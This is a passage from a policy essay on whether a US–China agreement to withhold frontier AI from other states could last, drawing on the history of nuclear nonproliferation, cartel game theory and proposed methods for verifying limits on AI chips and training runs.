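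### Did troublesome allies bring the superpowers together?

The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another of the forum's reviewers, accepts that the superpowers colluded once they had agreed on Article I, but he disagrees with Coe and Vaynman about why. He thinks the main causes were the growing Soviet ability to strike the United States and the question of Germany's future, though French quarrels with NATO and Chinese quarrels with Moscow may have had some influence.

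Nuti argues that in the 1950s Washington could share nuclear weapons with its allies at little risk to itself, because the Soviet Union could hardly hit American territory. Sharing strengthened NATO and gave the allies less reason to build their own bombs. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a careless or reckless ally might start a war that destroyed the United States. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made this danger clearer, and Washington wanted tighter control over every nuclear weapon on its side. Cooperation against proliferation was then part of a broader effort to stabilise the Cold War, especially in Europe.

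The Soviet evidence supports him on Germany. Nuti cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations had said the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb wouldn't cause serious international tension, but a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war. If trouble with a nuclear-armed ally had been Moscow's main motive, one would expect the diplomat to talk about China.

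Nuti's explanation fits Washington less well. Rusk named China as the chief American concern in 1964, but China was an adversary, so its bomb couldn't disrupt an American alliance from within, as France's could. "Strategic parity", Nuti's term for the Soviet achievement, is also a little strong for 1966, when the American arsenal was still several times larger than the Soviet one. Mutual vulnerability, which he also mentions, describes the situation better. Elisabeth Roehrlich, in the same forum, questions the timing in Coe and Vaynman's theory. The superpowers had already worked together to create the IAEA in the 1950s and to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, before the change in attitude that the theory describes.

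Both accounts are probably partly right, though they may not apply equally to both superpowers. If trouble with allies mattered most, Washington and Beijing might cooperate on AI once a third state's AI had embarrassed one of them. If Nuti is right, they would first have to feel endangered by each other, and a country confident of its lead may not feel endangered.

### The states they spared

The superpowers failed to stop Israel, India and Pakistan from getting the bomb, and they tried harder in some cases than in others. Research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller shows that Washington tried to prevent the Israeli, Pakistani and South African programmes. When that failed, it asked each government not to test its weapons or reveal them. President Nixon reached such an understanding with the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, in 1969.

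Rabinowitz and Miller count these deals as nonproliferation policy, because an open test might have led neighbours to arm. That seems fair but incomplete. Macdonald suspects that Washington would have pressed harder if these countries had mattered less to it, for example by selling Israel F-4 fighter jets only if it signed the NPT. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that Washington still objected to the Pakistani programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

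Moscow behaved similarly. In the late 1960s it resented India's criticism of the NPT, which might have encouraged West Germany to refuse the treaty too. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear India could help balance China. The Soviet government didn't criticise the test, but it later took part in the exporters' group formed in response, which restricted future nuclear sales.

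The superpowers sometimes pressed their own allies to give up nuclear programmes, and an ally's chances of keeping its programme depended largely on how much each side needed the other at the time. Bell (2023) includes West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that Washington coerced or persuaded out of their programmes, and all three depended on American protection. Pakistan was different after 1979, because the United States needed Pakistan's help at least as much as Pakistan needed American aid.

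Nuti compares nonproliferation to a luxury, something the superpowers could pursue when nothing more urgent was going on. The successes in West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan suggest that this is too dismissive. But Nuti does identify a weakness in any system that relies on two rivals for enforcement. During a crisis between them, each rival values its friends more and so is less willing to punish them.

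### The conditions, then and now

McDonnell compares the 1966 understanding with two failures: President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and the pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961. He concludes that cooperation is more likely to succeed when neither side expects to gain on the other, when leaders think years or decades ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide.

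All of these conditions were present in 1966. An agreement to keep others from the bomb didn't change the balance between the superpowers. The Chinese test had made both of them think about a future with many nuclear states. Moscow would have seen the ships if the United States had built the NATO fleet after all.

The testing pause ended after cheating turned out to be easier than expected. It began when American experts thought seismic sensors could detect secret tests. Data from the last American test series before the pause showed that hiding a test would be easier than they had believed, so Washington asked for many inspections on Soviet soil. Khrushchev would allow no more than three a year. By the summer of 1961, Kennedy's advisers were mainly discussing how to make Moscow take the blame for the breakdown, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September.

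Three cases, only one of them a lasting success, can't establish general rules. The pause doesn't fit those rules perfectly, since Moscow proposed it even though it would have preserved an American lead. Still, the condition about cheating looks like a serious problem for AI. A NATO fleet would have taken years to build in full view, while the United States could secretly send a model's weights to an ally, or China to a friendly state.

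Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, thinks the superpowers are still interested in nuclear cooperation, although they mostly no longer cooperate. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and Russia and China backed UN sanctions on North Korea. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has bought weapons from Iran and North Korea, and it now opposes pressure on either. China has called for relief from the North Korean sanctions since 2018, and its imports of Iranian oil are more than double their pre-2020 level. Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Dimming Prospects for U.S.-Russia Nonproliferation Cooperation*, also attribute the breakdown in cooperation between Washington and Moscow to Russia's changed priorities during the war.

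Petrovics argues for optimism because Russia and China have something to lose. If North Korea's arsenal grows and Chinese and Russian forces expand, Japan, South Korea, Poland or Germany may want American nuclear weapons on their soil or bombs of their own. Moscow feared much the same from West Germany in the 1960s. She also points out that the superpowers have often cooperated when relations were bad, which is true of the NPT.

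This makes a good case that cooperation would serve all three, but it doesn't explain what would make them resume cooperating. Russia faced the same long-term danger in 2022 and bought the weapons anyway, because it needed them for a war it was already fighting. In McDonnell's terms, its time horizon had shortened, and a shared long-term interest doesn't lengthen it. Petrovics' "promising first step" was for Washington to accept a Russian offer to extend New START by a year, but the treaty expired a month after her brief came out.

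## How did France and China respond to the US–Soviet nuclear bargain?

France and China refused to sign either of the major nuclear treaties that Washington and Moscow agreed on in the 1960s, the partial test ban of 1963 and the NPT of 1968. France was an American ally and China was a communist state that had fallen out with Moscow, but they made much the same complaint. Both joined the NPT in 1992, although its text had not changed.

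### The 1963 test ban

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though they could still test underground. France had tested its first bomb in 1960 and was planning a series of tests in the Pacific, and China was a little over a year from its first test.

President Charles de Gaulle announced at a press conference on 29 July that France would not sign. Time's *Cold War* quotes him saying the agreement "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us". He said it would not remove the danger of nuclear war or slow the arms race, so France would go on arming itself. He suggested that the four nuclear powers meet to discuss practical steps such as dismantling missiles and bombers.

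De Gaulle's refusal followed from his view of the world. In *Conférence de presse de Charles de Gaulle* (1962), he started from the "atomic fact", which he said held the fate of every people in suspense. In January 1963 he added that nobody could say whether the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend Europe. If he was right, France's survival would depend on a decision in Washington unless it had its own bomb.

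Kennedy offered France an incentive to cooperate. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, his letter to de Gaulle referred to possible American nuclear assistance, and he wanted Moscow to keep quiet if de Gaulle refused anyway. In *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, he asked de Gaulle to keep the French position open while the two governments explored the problem. That same month, Washington was also considering force against China's nuclear programme, and Kennedy had Harriman sound out Khrushchev about acting against it.

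On 31 July, China called for all nuclear weapons to be banned and destroyed, and for a conference of heads of government on how to do so, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction of Nuclear Weapons*. Premier Zhou Enlai sent the proposal to every government in a letter printed in Peking Review (1963). According to a hostile article on Taiwan Today, the statement also called the test ban a "dirty fraud" because it separated the end of testing from a ban on the weapons. In Beijing's view, this made it legal for the three powers to keep making, storing and using nuclear weapons.

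A week later, China's ambassador in Warsaw, Wang Bingnan, made the same case to his American counterpart. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), he argued that the nuclear powers could use the treaty to consolidate their monopoly while restricting other countries. Beijing had earlier warned Moscow not to promise that China would make no nuclear weapons.

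The Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) pointed out that the treaty placed identical obligations on every party and that more than 90 states had already signed. It also reminded Beijing that Mao had signed a manifesto in 1957 demanding an immediate end to nuclear tests as a first step towards abolition. This last point was effective but not decisive, since the 1963 treaty didn't end tests and abolition didn't follow.

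The claim about identical obligations is true but slightly misleading, because equal rules burden a latecomer more. The Soviet government said in the same reply that its deterrent rested on types of weapon that underground tests do not improve. It had already tested those weapons in the atmosphere, and China would have had to give up the chance to do the same.

In August 1963, Moscow also argued that two or three bombs would solve nothing for China and would exhaust its economy, according to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*. China tested a hydrogen bomb less than four years later.

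When Peking Radio accused the two superpowers of colluding to keep China from the bomb, the State Department dismissed the charge as propaganda, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. The department was right that Moscow had not agreed to any joint action, but Kennedy had just tried to arrange some, so Beijing had more reason for suspicion than the department admitted.

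### The NPT and the charge of condominium

France had decided to stay out of the NPT by the time the superpowers had a final draft. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained why in *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a confidential note to its embassies dated 3 April 1968. The ministry described the treaty as part of a joint American and Soviet effort to consolidate the existing world balance "under their dual control". It said France would not take part in an arrangement that would "consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalize discrimination between States" and did nothing for disarmament.

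France did little to obstruct the treaty, however. Washington and Moscow had paired it with a Security Council resolution offering vague protection to states without nuclear weapons. French officials considered vetoing the resolution, which might have defeated the treaty as well, but decided against it, partly because most states without nuclear weapons wanted the treaty.

On 12 June France's UN ambassador, Armand Bérard, told the General Assembly that France would abstain and would not sign the treaty. He promised that France would nonetheless behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it" (French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons*, 1968). The nuclear powers welcomed the promise.

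The promise required little of France. A nuclear-weapon state that joined the treaty would keep its arsenal, so behaving like one mainly meant not helping other countries get the bomb. France was still willing to sell plutonium plants. It was the supplier of the plant that South Korea gave up under American pressure, and in the 1970s it also agreed to sell one to Pakistan. Both plants would have been under international inspection, so the sales arguably complied with the treaty's wording.

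China's response was much angrier. Peking Review (1968) printed a commentary from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which called the NPT "a big plot and a big fraud". The commentary objected that the superpowers could build as many nuclear weapons as they liked and hadn't promised not to use them on non-nuclear states. Those states would lose the right to arm in self-defence and have to accept limits on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The commentary compared this to letting magistrates burn down houses while forbidding ordinary people to light a lamp. It also accused the superpowers of trying to encircle China by extending their protection to India and other neighbours.

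In 1963 Peking Radio said that the test ban would bind China "hand and foot". In 1968 the *People's Daily* used the same phrase to describe what the NPT would do to the non-nuclear states. China had tested a nuclear weapon in between, so the restrictions it was now denouncing did not apply to it.

France returned to the theme in 1973, when Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed an agreement on preventing nuclear war. Each side promised to consult the other urgently if a dispute between them, or between either of them and another country, risked nuclear war. To the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, this looked like condominium, joint rule by two great powers over others. The Americans replied that the text expressly preserved each side's obligations to its allies. But in October the superpowers worked out a ceasefire in the Arab–Israeli war without consulting the Europeans,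 and Jobert complained that they had treated Europe as a "non-person".

### How good was the argument?

France and China argued that the agreements left the two large arsenals alone, restricted only weaker states, and were negotiated without the people they affected.

The charge about the arsenals was accurate in 1968. India and Sweden had proposed tying the treaty to progress on disarmament, but Washington and Moscow refused because they thought mixing the two subjects would wreck the negotiations. They offered the promise in Article VI instead. On the day the treaty opened for signature, they also made a start by announcing talks on limiting missiles and bombers.

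The NPT's new obligations also fell almost entirely on states without the bomb, but this doesn't show that the treaty was bad for them. As the French note of April acknowledged, most of these states couldn't have built a bomb anyway and gained from their neighbours' promises not to build one. The Chinese commentary left this out, though it is probably the main reason so many governments signed a treaty they considered unfair.

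The complaint about exclusion is harder to assess. The superpowers did treat the other delegations in Geneva badly. When Sweden proposed inspections for all states, nuclear or not, the Americans and Soviets asked the committee not to discuss the subject, then presented a finished text a few months later. In New York they accepted some late changes, which the French called "more apparent than real". Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador, told the critics that if each insisted on its own idea of a perfect treaty, there would be no treaty.

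France, however, had a seat in Geneva but left it empty. An essay from the Wilson Center explains this partly as a protest against the presence of states without nuclear weapons. In 1963, de Gaulle had proposed a conference of four nuclear powers. China, which had no seat at the UN until 1971, asked for a conference of every government. Both thought Washington and Moscow shouldn't decide alone, but France's alternative was hardly more inclusive.

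In private, French officials weren't opposed to a privileged status for nuclear states, either. In February 1967 Francis Perrin, the head of France's atomic energy commission, wrote that it was no accident that the five nuclear states were also the five permanent members of the Security Council. He thought the same deep reasons of geography and population explained both. He also worried that a West German bomb would end France's political dominance among the six members of the European Communities.

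### Why both joined in 1992

President François Mitterrand announced in June 1991 that France would sign the NPT. The Los Angeles Times (1991) noted that this left China as the only permanent member of the Security Council outside the treaty, which had more than 140 parties. China's premier, Li Peng, said that August that China would join too. China joined in March 1992, and France on 3 August 1992. According to *France Signed the NPT* (1992), France had earlier objected to the treaty on the principle of equity and because it wanted an independent foreign policy.

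The treaty was no fairer than before, but circumstances had changed. The Soviet Union had collapsed in December 1991, so there were no longer two superpowers to rule jointly. Washington and Moscow had also agreed to cut their arsenals, which weakened the complaint that they only ever disarmed others. The Gulf War had made an Iraqi bomb seem more urgent than American privilege.

France and China had also finished most of the weapons development that the treaties might have hindered. By 1992 France had carried out around two hundred nuclear tests and had nuclear missiles on submarines. Both countries had stopped testing in the atmosphere, France after 1974 and China after 1980, so they were following the test ban they had refused to sign.

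China's motives are less certain. It probably joined partly to reduce its isolation, since the French decision had left it exposed and its government was still trying to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Joining before 1995 also gave both countries a say in whether to extend the treaty.

None of this would have been enough if joining the treaty had required France and China to disarm. Both had tested nuclear weapons before the 1967 cutoff, so the treaty they denounced had always recognised them as nuclear-weapon states, and they could join at any time and keep their arsenals. Yet they stayed out for 24 years, which suggests that privileged status is necessary to persuade a state in their position to join, but not sufficient.

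### India had the complaint without the place

India, which had taken part in the negotiations, objected to the same features of the NPT. The Indian journalist Girilal Jain called the arrangement a duopoly at the time, and argued in *Russo-American Duopoly* that even the superpowers' disagreements worked to their mutual advantage. They had kept the right to test underground partly because they couldn't agree on inspections, but they also needed those tests to develop new weapons.

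Indian diplomats accepted the principle of nonproliferation and asked for a better balance of obligations. They wanted binding steps towards disarmament, the right to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, and protection from nuclear attack. Protection mattered because India had lost a border war to China in 1962 and China had since acquired the bomb. The superpowers offered a Security Council resolution that added nothing to what the UN Charter already required, and India made its disappointment plain.

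France and India both abstained in the 1968 vote, but France could join later with its arsenal intact. India tested a device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cutoff, and could only have joined by giving up nuclear weapons. When it tested again in 1998, the politician Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, described the system as "nuclear apartheid". The Security Council, including France and China, responded to the tests with a unanimous resolution stating that India could not have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

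India eventually got some of what it wanted. In 2008, after strong American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the requirement to allow inspections of all its nuclear facilities. But India still isn't recognised as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Under a US–China agreement on AI, any capable third state, even France, would be in India's legal position, because signing would mean giving up frontier AI while the US and China kept it. France refused to join the nuclear treaty for a generation, then joined as a nuclear-armed state. A third state could do the same with AI only if the agreement allowed new holders.

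Most states with advanced AI companies might not be able to respond as India did, though. India could build a bomb with its own reactors and scientists, while they depend on chips that the United States can withhold. West Germany was in a similar position in 1968. It thought the NPT violated its "equal rights", and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, said that West Germany would sign whether it wanted to or not. It signed after obtaining American assurances about a future European nuclear force and a role for Europe's own inspectors.

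The non-nuclear states that could soon have built a bomb were slow to join the NPT. None of them was among the 62 states that had signed by 10 July 1968. West Germany, Italy and Japan signed over the next two years but didn't ratify until 1975 and 1976. The delay was tolerable because they weren't building bombs in the meantime. There would be less time to bring states into an AI agreement, because those whose signatures mattered most could keep training better models while they negotiated.

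## Can an agreement between only two holders last?

The United States and China could promise each other to limit their own AI, to keep frontier AI from everyone else, or to do both. The MIRI draft includes both promises, but a nonproliferation regime strictly needs only the second. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear weapons from West Germany without ending their own arms race.

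Self-restraint by the two holders works less well without limits on third states. If the holders stopped training larger models and nobody restrained third states, those states would catch up and the holders would want to resume.

### How a holder could let others in

A holder could break the promise to keep others out by giving an ally a model's weights, selling chips or publishing weights. A transfer to an ally would be the hardest to notice, because the weights fit on a few hard drives and the ally would have good reason to keep the transfer secret. Chip sales would be easier to notice because chips are bulky, and the other holder would have more time to find out because turning chips into a frontier model takes months. If a holder published weights, the other holder could see the release itself.

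A holder can also undo some breaches more fully than others. It can stop shipping chips, and the ones it has already sold will become outdated, but it can't recall model weights once it has shared them.

Some breaches might not be deliberate. A Chinese company could publish a model that its government had meant to restrict, or someone could steal one from an American data centre. The other government would then have to decide whether the breach was deliberate.

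### Compliance as a repeated game

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of sellers that agree to keep prices high. Every member gains from the agreement, but each would gain more by secretly undercutting the others. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the members deal with each other only once, each member earns more by cheating, whatever the others do. If they expect to keep dealing with each other, a cheat risks losing the gains from future cooperation.

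Let *T* be what a holder gets in a period when it cheats alone, *R* what it gets when both comply, and *P* what it gets when both cheat, with *T* > *R* > *P*. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. Suppose that each holder complies until it sees the other cheat, and then cheats for good. A holder that always complies gets *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. One that cheats gets *T* once and *P* ever after, or *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Compliance is at least as good if

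*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In an invented example, *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1. A government that cheats gains 2 in the first period and loses 2 in every later one, so *d* has to be at least 0.5 for it to comply. It could therefore care only half as much about the next period as about this one and still comply.

Suppose cheating stays hidden for three periods. The cheater collects 5 three times before the other side reacts, and the condition becomes *d*³ ≥ 0.5, so *d* must be at least about 0.79. If cheating stays hidden for six periods, *d* must be at least about 0.89.

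The weight *d* reflects both patience and the chance that the agreement will still exist and matter in the next period. If leaders think there is a one in four chance that it will lapse in any period, *d* can't be higher than 0.75, and three hidden periods are already too many. A prize large enough to end the competition would remove the later periods from the calculation.

The two holders would probably be less tempted to break a promise to keep others out than a promise to restrain themselves. A holder that secretly trains a better model keeps all of the advantage, while one that equips an ally creates another capable state that may leak the model or stop taking advice, as the United States and the Soviet Union both found with nuclear weapons. However, a secret transfer of weights might take longer to detect than secret training.

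*T* can also change over time. Rotemberg and Saloner, who studied cartels in industries with fluctuating demand, find that the temptation to cheat is often greatest when demand is high. Members can lower their prices in a boom so that there is less to gain from cheating. Forbidding chip sales would likewise be difficult during a boom in AI spending, and the holders might do better to permit more of them.

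### Telling a breach from bad luck

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats cartel stability as a problem of information. A member profits from any violation it can keep secret, so enforcement consists mainly of detection. Once the others know about a price cut, they can match it. A cartel that detects cheating slowly has to either keep its prices close to the competitive level, so that cheating gains little, or limit itself to areas it can police.

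Stigler's firms can't see each other's prices, so they watch for customers who leave. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but after losing perhaps 400 out of 1,000, he will conclude the die is unfair. The two AI holders would have far fewer events to judge by. If a South Korean company suddenly released a much better model, Beijing might suspect American help, but the company might also have hired well, distilled someone else's model or had a good idea.

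Many small breaches are easier to catch than a single big one. Stigler calculates that if a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about each secret price cut, its chance of hearing about at least one is 63% after 100 cuts and almost 100% after 1,000. By the same reasoning, selling chips to hundreds of companies is more likely to be detected than giving model weights to one ally.

If the two holders divided enforcement between them, with Washington responsible for its allies and Beijing for its partners, each would be policing the states it is most tempted to help. Cartels can make cheating easier to detect with a similar division, in which each customer is assigned to one seller and any customer who moves is evidence of cheating. That works because cheating in such a cartel means taking another seller's customer, whereas the most likely violation of an AI agreement between two holders is equipping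 one's own ally.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, work out what firms in a cartel should do when evidence of cheating stays ambiguous. The firms see only the market price, which falls if someone overproduces but also if demand is weak. They agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they all produce at the competitive level for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

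In this equilibrium nobody ever cheats, and everyone knows it. The firms still have to fight a price war each time the price falls too low, because otherwise they could overproduce without being punished and the cartel would collapse. The estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s correspond to roughly one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks. Periodic breakdowns can therefore be part of a working agreement rather than a sign that it is failing.

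Two AI holders could use the same method only with penalties they can reverse, such as a pause in chip exports or in access to models. If a suspicious event allowed both to train without limits for ten weeks, or to give model weights to their allies, the new models and shared weights would remain after the penalty ended. A few false alarms would therefore undo most of the agreement.

### What changes with only two members

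Judging by Stigler's figures, cheating is easier to detect between two sellers than among three. In a market with 20 buyers, of whom 95% normally return to the same seller, a price-cutter with two rivals could take extra business worth 11.3% of its average sales from each before either became suspicious, or about 23% in all. With one rival, it could take only 6.9%, because any customer one seller loses must have gone to the other.

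In AI, each holder would likewise have only one other to suspect. This is an advantage, though a smaller one than in Stigler's model, because the accused government could still blame a thief or the third state's own engineers. Retaliation is also simpler with two holders because there is no one else to hurt, while Green and Porter's firms can't punish a suspect without hurting all the others.

Larger cartels have a different advantage because their members can pool what they know. In one of Stigler's examples, with ten sellers and 100 buyers, a price-cutter could increase its sales by about 50% without detection if its nine rivals each watched alone, but by only 29% if they shared information. The United States and China would have nobody to share information with, unless they trusted states excluded from the agreement to help monitor it.

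Real markets with two sellers don't always behave like cartels either. Stigler compared newspaper advertising rates in 53 American cities in 1939, adjusting for circulation. Rates were about 5% above the average in cities with one evening paper and about 5% below it in cities with two. The difference isn't much larger than its margin of error, and nobody knows whether those papers were trying to collude, but it is some evidence that having only one rival doesn't guarantee cooperation.

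The bigger problem with having only two members is enforcing the agreement after a breach. The NPT survived North Korea's departure because nearly everyone else stayed. An agreement between two holders ends when either leaves, and no third member can judge the evidence or join in the punishment. The injured holder's strongest sanction is to leave, which means giving up everything it still gets from the agreement. The other holder will know that it may prefer to overlook the breach.

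NIPP (2026), published by an American think tank sceptical of arms control, claims that Washington has behaved this way before. In its account, the United States is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the process, and it keeps observing agreements that its opponents have abandoned. This is a partisan reading, and the United States did leave the INF Treaty in 2019. But it left years after first accusing Russia of breaking the treaty, so detecting a breach doesn't guarantee a quick response. Penalties short of withdrawal would help if the holders agreed on them in advance.

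Outsiders can also break up a cartel whose members all comply. Green and Porter leave this out by assuming a fixed set of firms, but Stigler points out that the price a cartel can charge depends on how easily newcomers can enter the market. The more the holders charged for access to their models, or the more often they cut it off, the more reason other states would have to build their own. Limits on the holders' own training would make it easier for those states to catch up, because the models they were trying to match would have stopped improving. Generous access would give other states less reason to enter, but it would also reduce the value of being a holder.

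### Why a lasting deal is hard to negotiate

The repeated game suggests that an agreement is safer when both sides expect it to last. Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that the same expectation makes an agreement harder to reach. Two states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and the longer the terms will bind them, the more reason each has to hold out for better ones.

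In his model, the states first wait for each other to concede, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under whichever terms they chose. One state prefers terms *x* and the other prefers *y*. Going without a deal costs them *c*₁ and *c*₂ in each period, and both discount the future at a rate *r*. If neither concedes at once, the average wait is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

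In Fearon's worked example, the discount rate is 10% a year and the average wait is one year. Halving the rate would double the wait. The wait also grows with the gap between the two sets of terms and shrinks when the two sides lose more by going without a deal.

The terms also affect whether the deal survives. In the earlier illustration, both holders got 3 from compliance. If the terms instead gave one holder 4 and the other 2, the disadvantaged holder would need a *d* of at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75, instead of 0.5. It would be as reliable as before only if the alternative were worse for it, for example if mutual cheating gave it −1 instead of 1. So a weaker state may keep to an unequal deal, as long as it agrees that it is weaker.

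Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and concluded that this gave the United States bargaining power "which should not be cheaply relinquished". He knew the arms race was expensive, but he expected Moscow to give in first. An American official who looks at Huawei's output today could easily reason the same way, and a Chinese official who expects Huawei to catch up would also want to wait.

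The theory does not hold in some models where states can offer compromises, because the states agree immediately however patient they are. Fearon also calls his evidence preliminary. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a similar tension between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's wish for the best terms, an idea it traces to the economist Thomas Schelling.

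The two holders could reduce the stakes by agreeing for a short time. Fearon expects states to settle short-term agreements faster, and the holders would have less reason to bargain hard over a one-year ban on selling certain chips than over a permanent treaty. But each holder would also lose less future cooperation by cheating, and the bargaining would start again a year later.

Jane Vaynman finds in her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty from domestic changes, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible, according to a summary on New Books Network. Political instability also lowers *d*, so a change of leader might help states reach an agreement but make it harder to keep.

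### When monitoring reveals too much

Better monitoring could address slow detection, but rivals often refuse it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that they do so because inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm secretly and the other wants assurance that it hasn't. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, which sets a minimum level of openness. It also can't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. An online appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

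They also conclude that if monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying, rivals could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the victim of a breach would know at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This may be too optimistic for AI, because a holder that had stopped training and let its researchers leave would respond more slowly than if it had never signed.

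The historical cases fit the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. They didn't limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military production and only inspectors could have kept track of what they were making. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had.

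After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned the superpowers' land-based intermediate-range missiles, is a more hopeful example. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The negotiators settled on narrower access. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of the other missiles made there.

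AI looks more like the aircraft than the battleships because it mixes civilian and military uses, which *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes as a dilemma for arms control. A large data centre may hold a company's model weights, training methods and customer data, and sometimes military work. Counting the chips exposes little of this, but checking what they are doing could expose nearly all of it.

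The level of the limit also affects how much monitoring an agreement needs. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state capable of building nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring under a ban than under a limit of a hundred weapons, because one hidden weapon matters more when the other side has none. By the same logic, a high cap on training compute would need less intrusive monitoring than the MIRI draft's much lower limits, but it would also do less to prevent the danger the draft addresses.

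### What inspectors could check in AI

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys methods the United States and China might use to check on each other. It assumes that an agreement has strong political support and that any cheater has the resources of a state. Some methods would be available almost at once, but most would take years of research.

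| Method | Readiness, as estimated in 2024 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Immediate | Inspectors inside data centres |
| Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips | Probably minor changes to existing technology | Physical access and monitoring, but no access to code |
| Adding a secure processor to existing chips | Probably under two years to design and test one version | Retrofitting, and protection against tampering |
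| Chips that report their own location | Probably needs more secure chips | No entry to the data centre |
| Re-running part of a declared workload | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Handing over details of the workload |

Bandwidth limits are one of the more promising verification options. Training across many chips requires moving much more data between them than answering users' questions does. Inspectors could, for example, let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still serve users but couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run, and the inspectors wouldn't have to read any code. In this respect, a bandwidth limit resembles the missile sensor.

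Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain for chips is narrow. But developers are getting better at spreading a training run across many sites, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small sites too. It would also be difficult to prove that chips the inspectors already know about aren't contributing to a forbidden run, and their survey describes no single method that would prove it.

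The November 2024 survey concludes that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, since physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. This is reasonable as engineering but less encouraging given Coe and Vaynman's theory, because the methods that are ready tend to put a rival's inspectors inside the building, and the less intrusive ones mostly need more work. Some of that work could have been finished by now if governments had paid for it at the time.

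The survey also mainly addresses the promise of self-restraint. It covers methods for verifying where chips are, whether known chips are running a large training job, and whether a model under evaluation is the real one. Tracking chips would help enforce a ban on selling them, but none of these checks would show that a holder had kept its weights from an ally. The closest method is to secure the weights so that they can't leave a data centre and let the rival closely monitor that data centre, even though it houses the holder's best model.

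## What happens if each side expects the winner to take everything?

Detection deters cheating only if the injured side can still retaliate. In the cartel models, that side retaliates by ending its own cooperation in later rounds, but if a single breach could end the competition, there might be no later rounds.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let its owner dominate the world. In the usual scenario, an AI that is good at research helps design a better AI, which designs a better one still, until the owner has weapons or cyberattacks that no rival can resist. Nobody knows whether this could happen, but an agreement could fail just because one of the two governments thinks it might.

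### The repeated game with a prize

In the earlier invented example, each holder got 3 per period while both complied. If one cheated while the other complied, the cheat got 5 in that period, and both got 1 in every period afterward. Compliance was worthwhile if *d*, the weight on the next period, was at least 0.5.

Now suppose that cheating also has a probability *q* of winning the competition outright, and that winning is worth 10 a period for ever. If the bid fails, the cheat gets 1 a period as before. These numbers are only an illustration too. After the first period, a cheat can expect 10*q* + (1 − *q*) a period on average, which is 1 + 9*q*. Compliance is at least as good if

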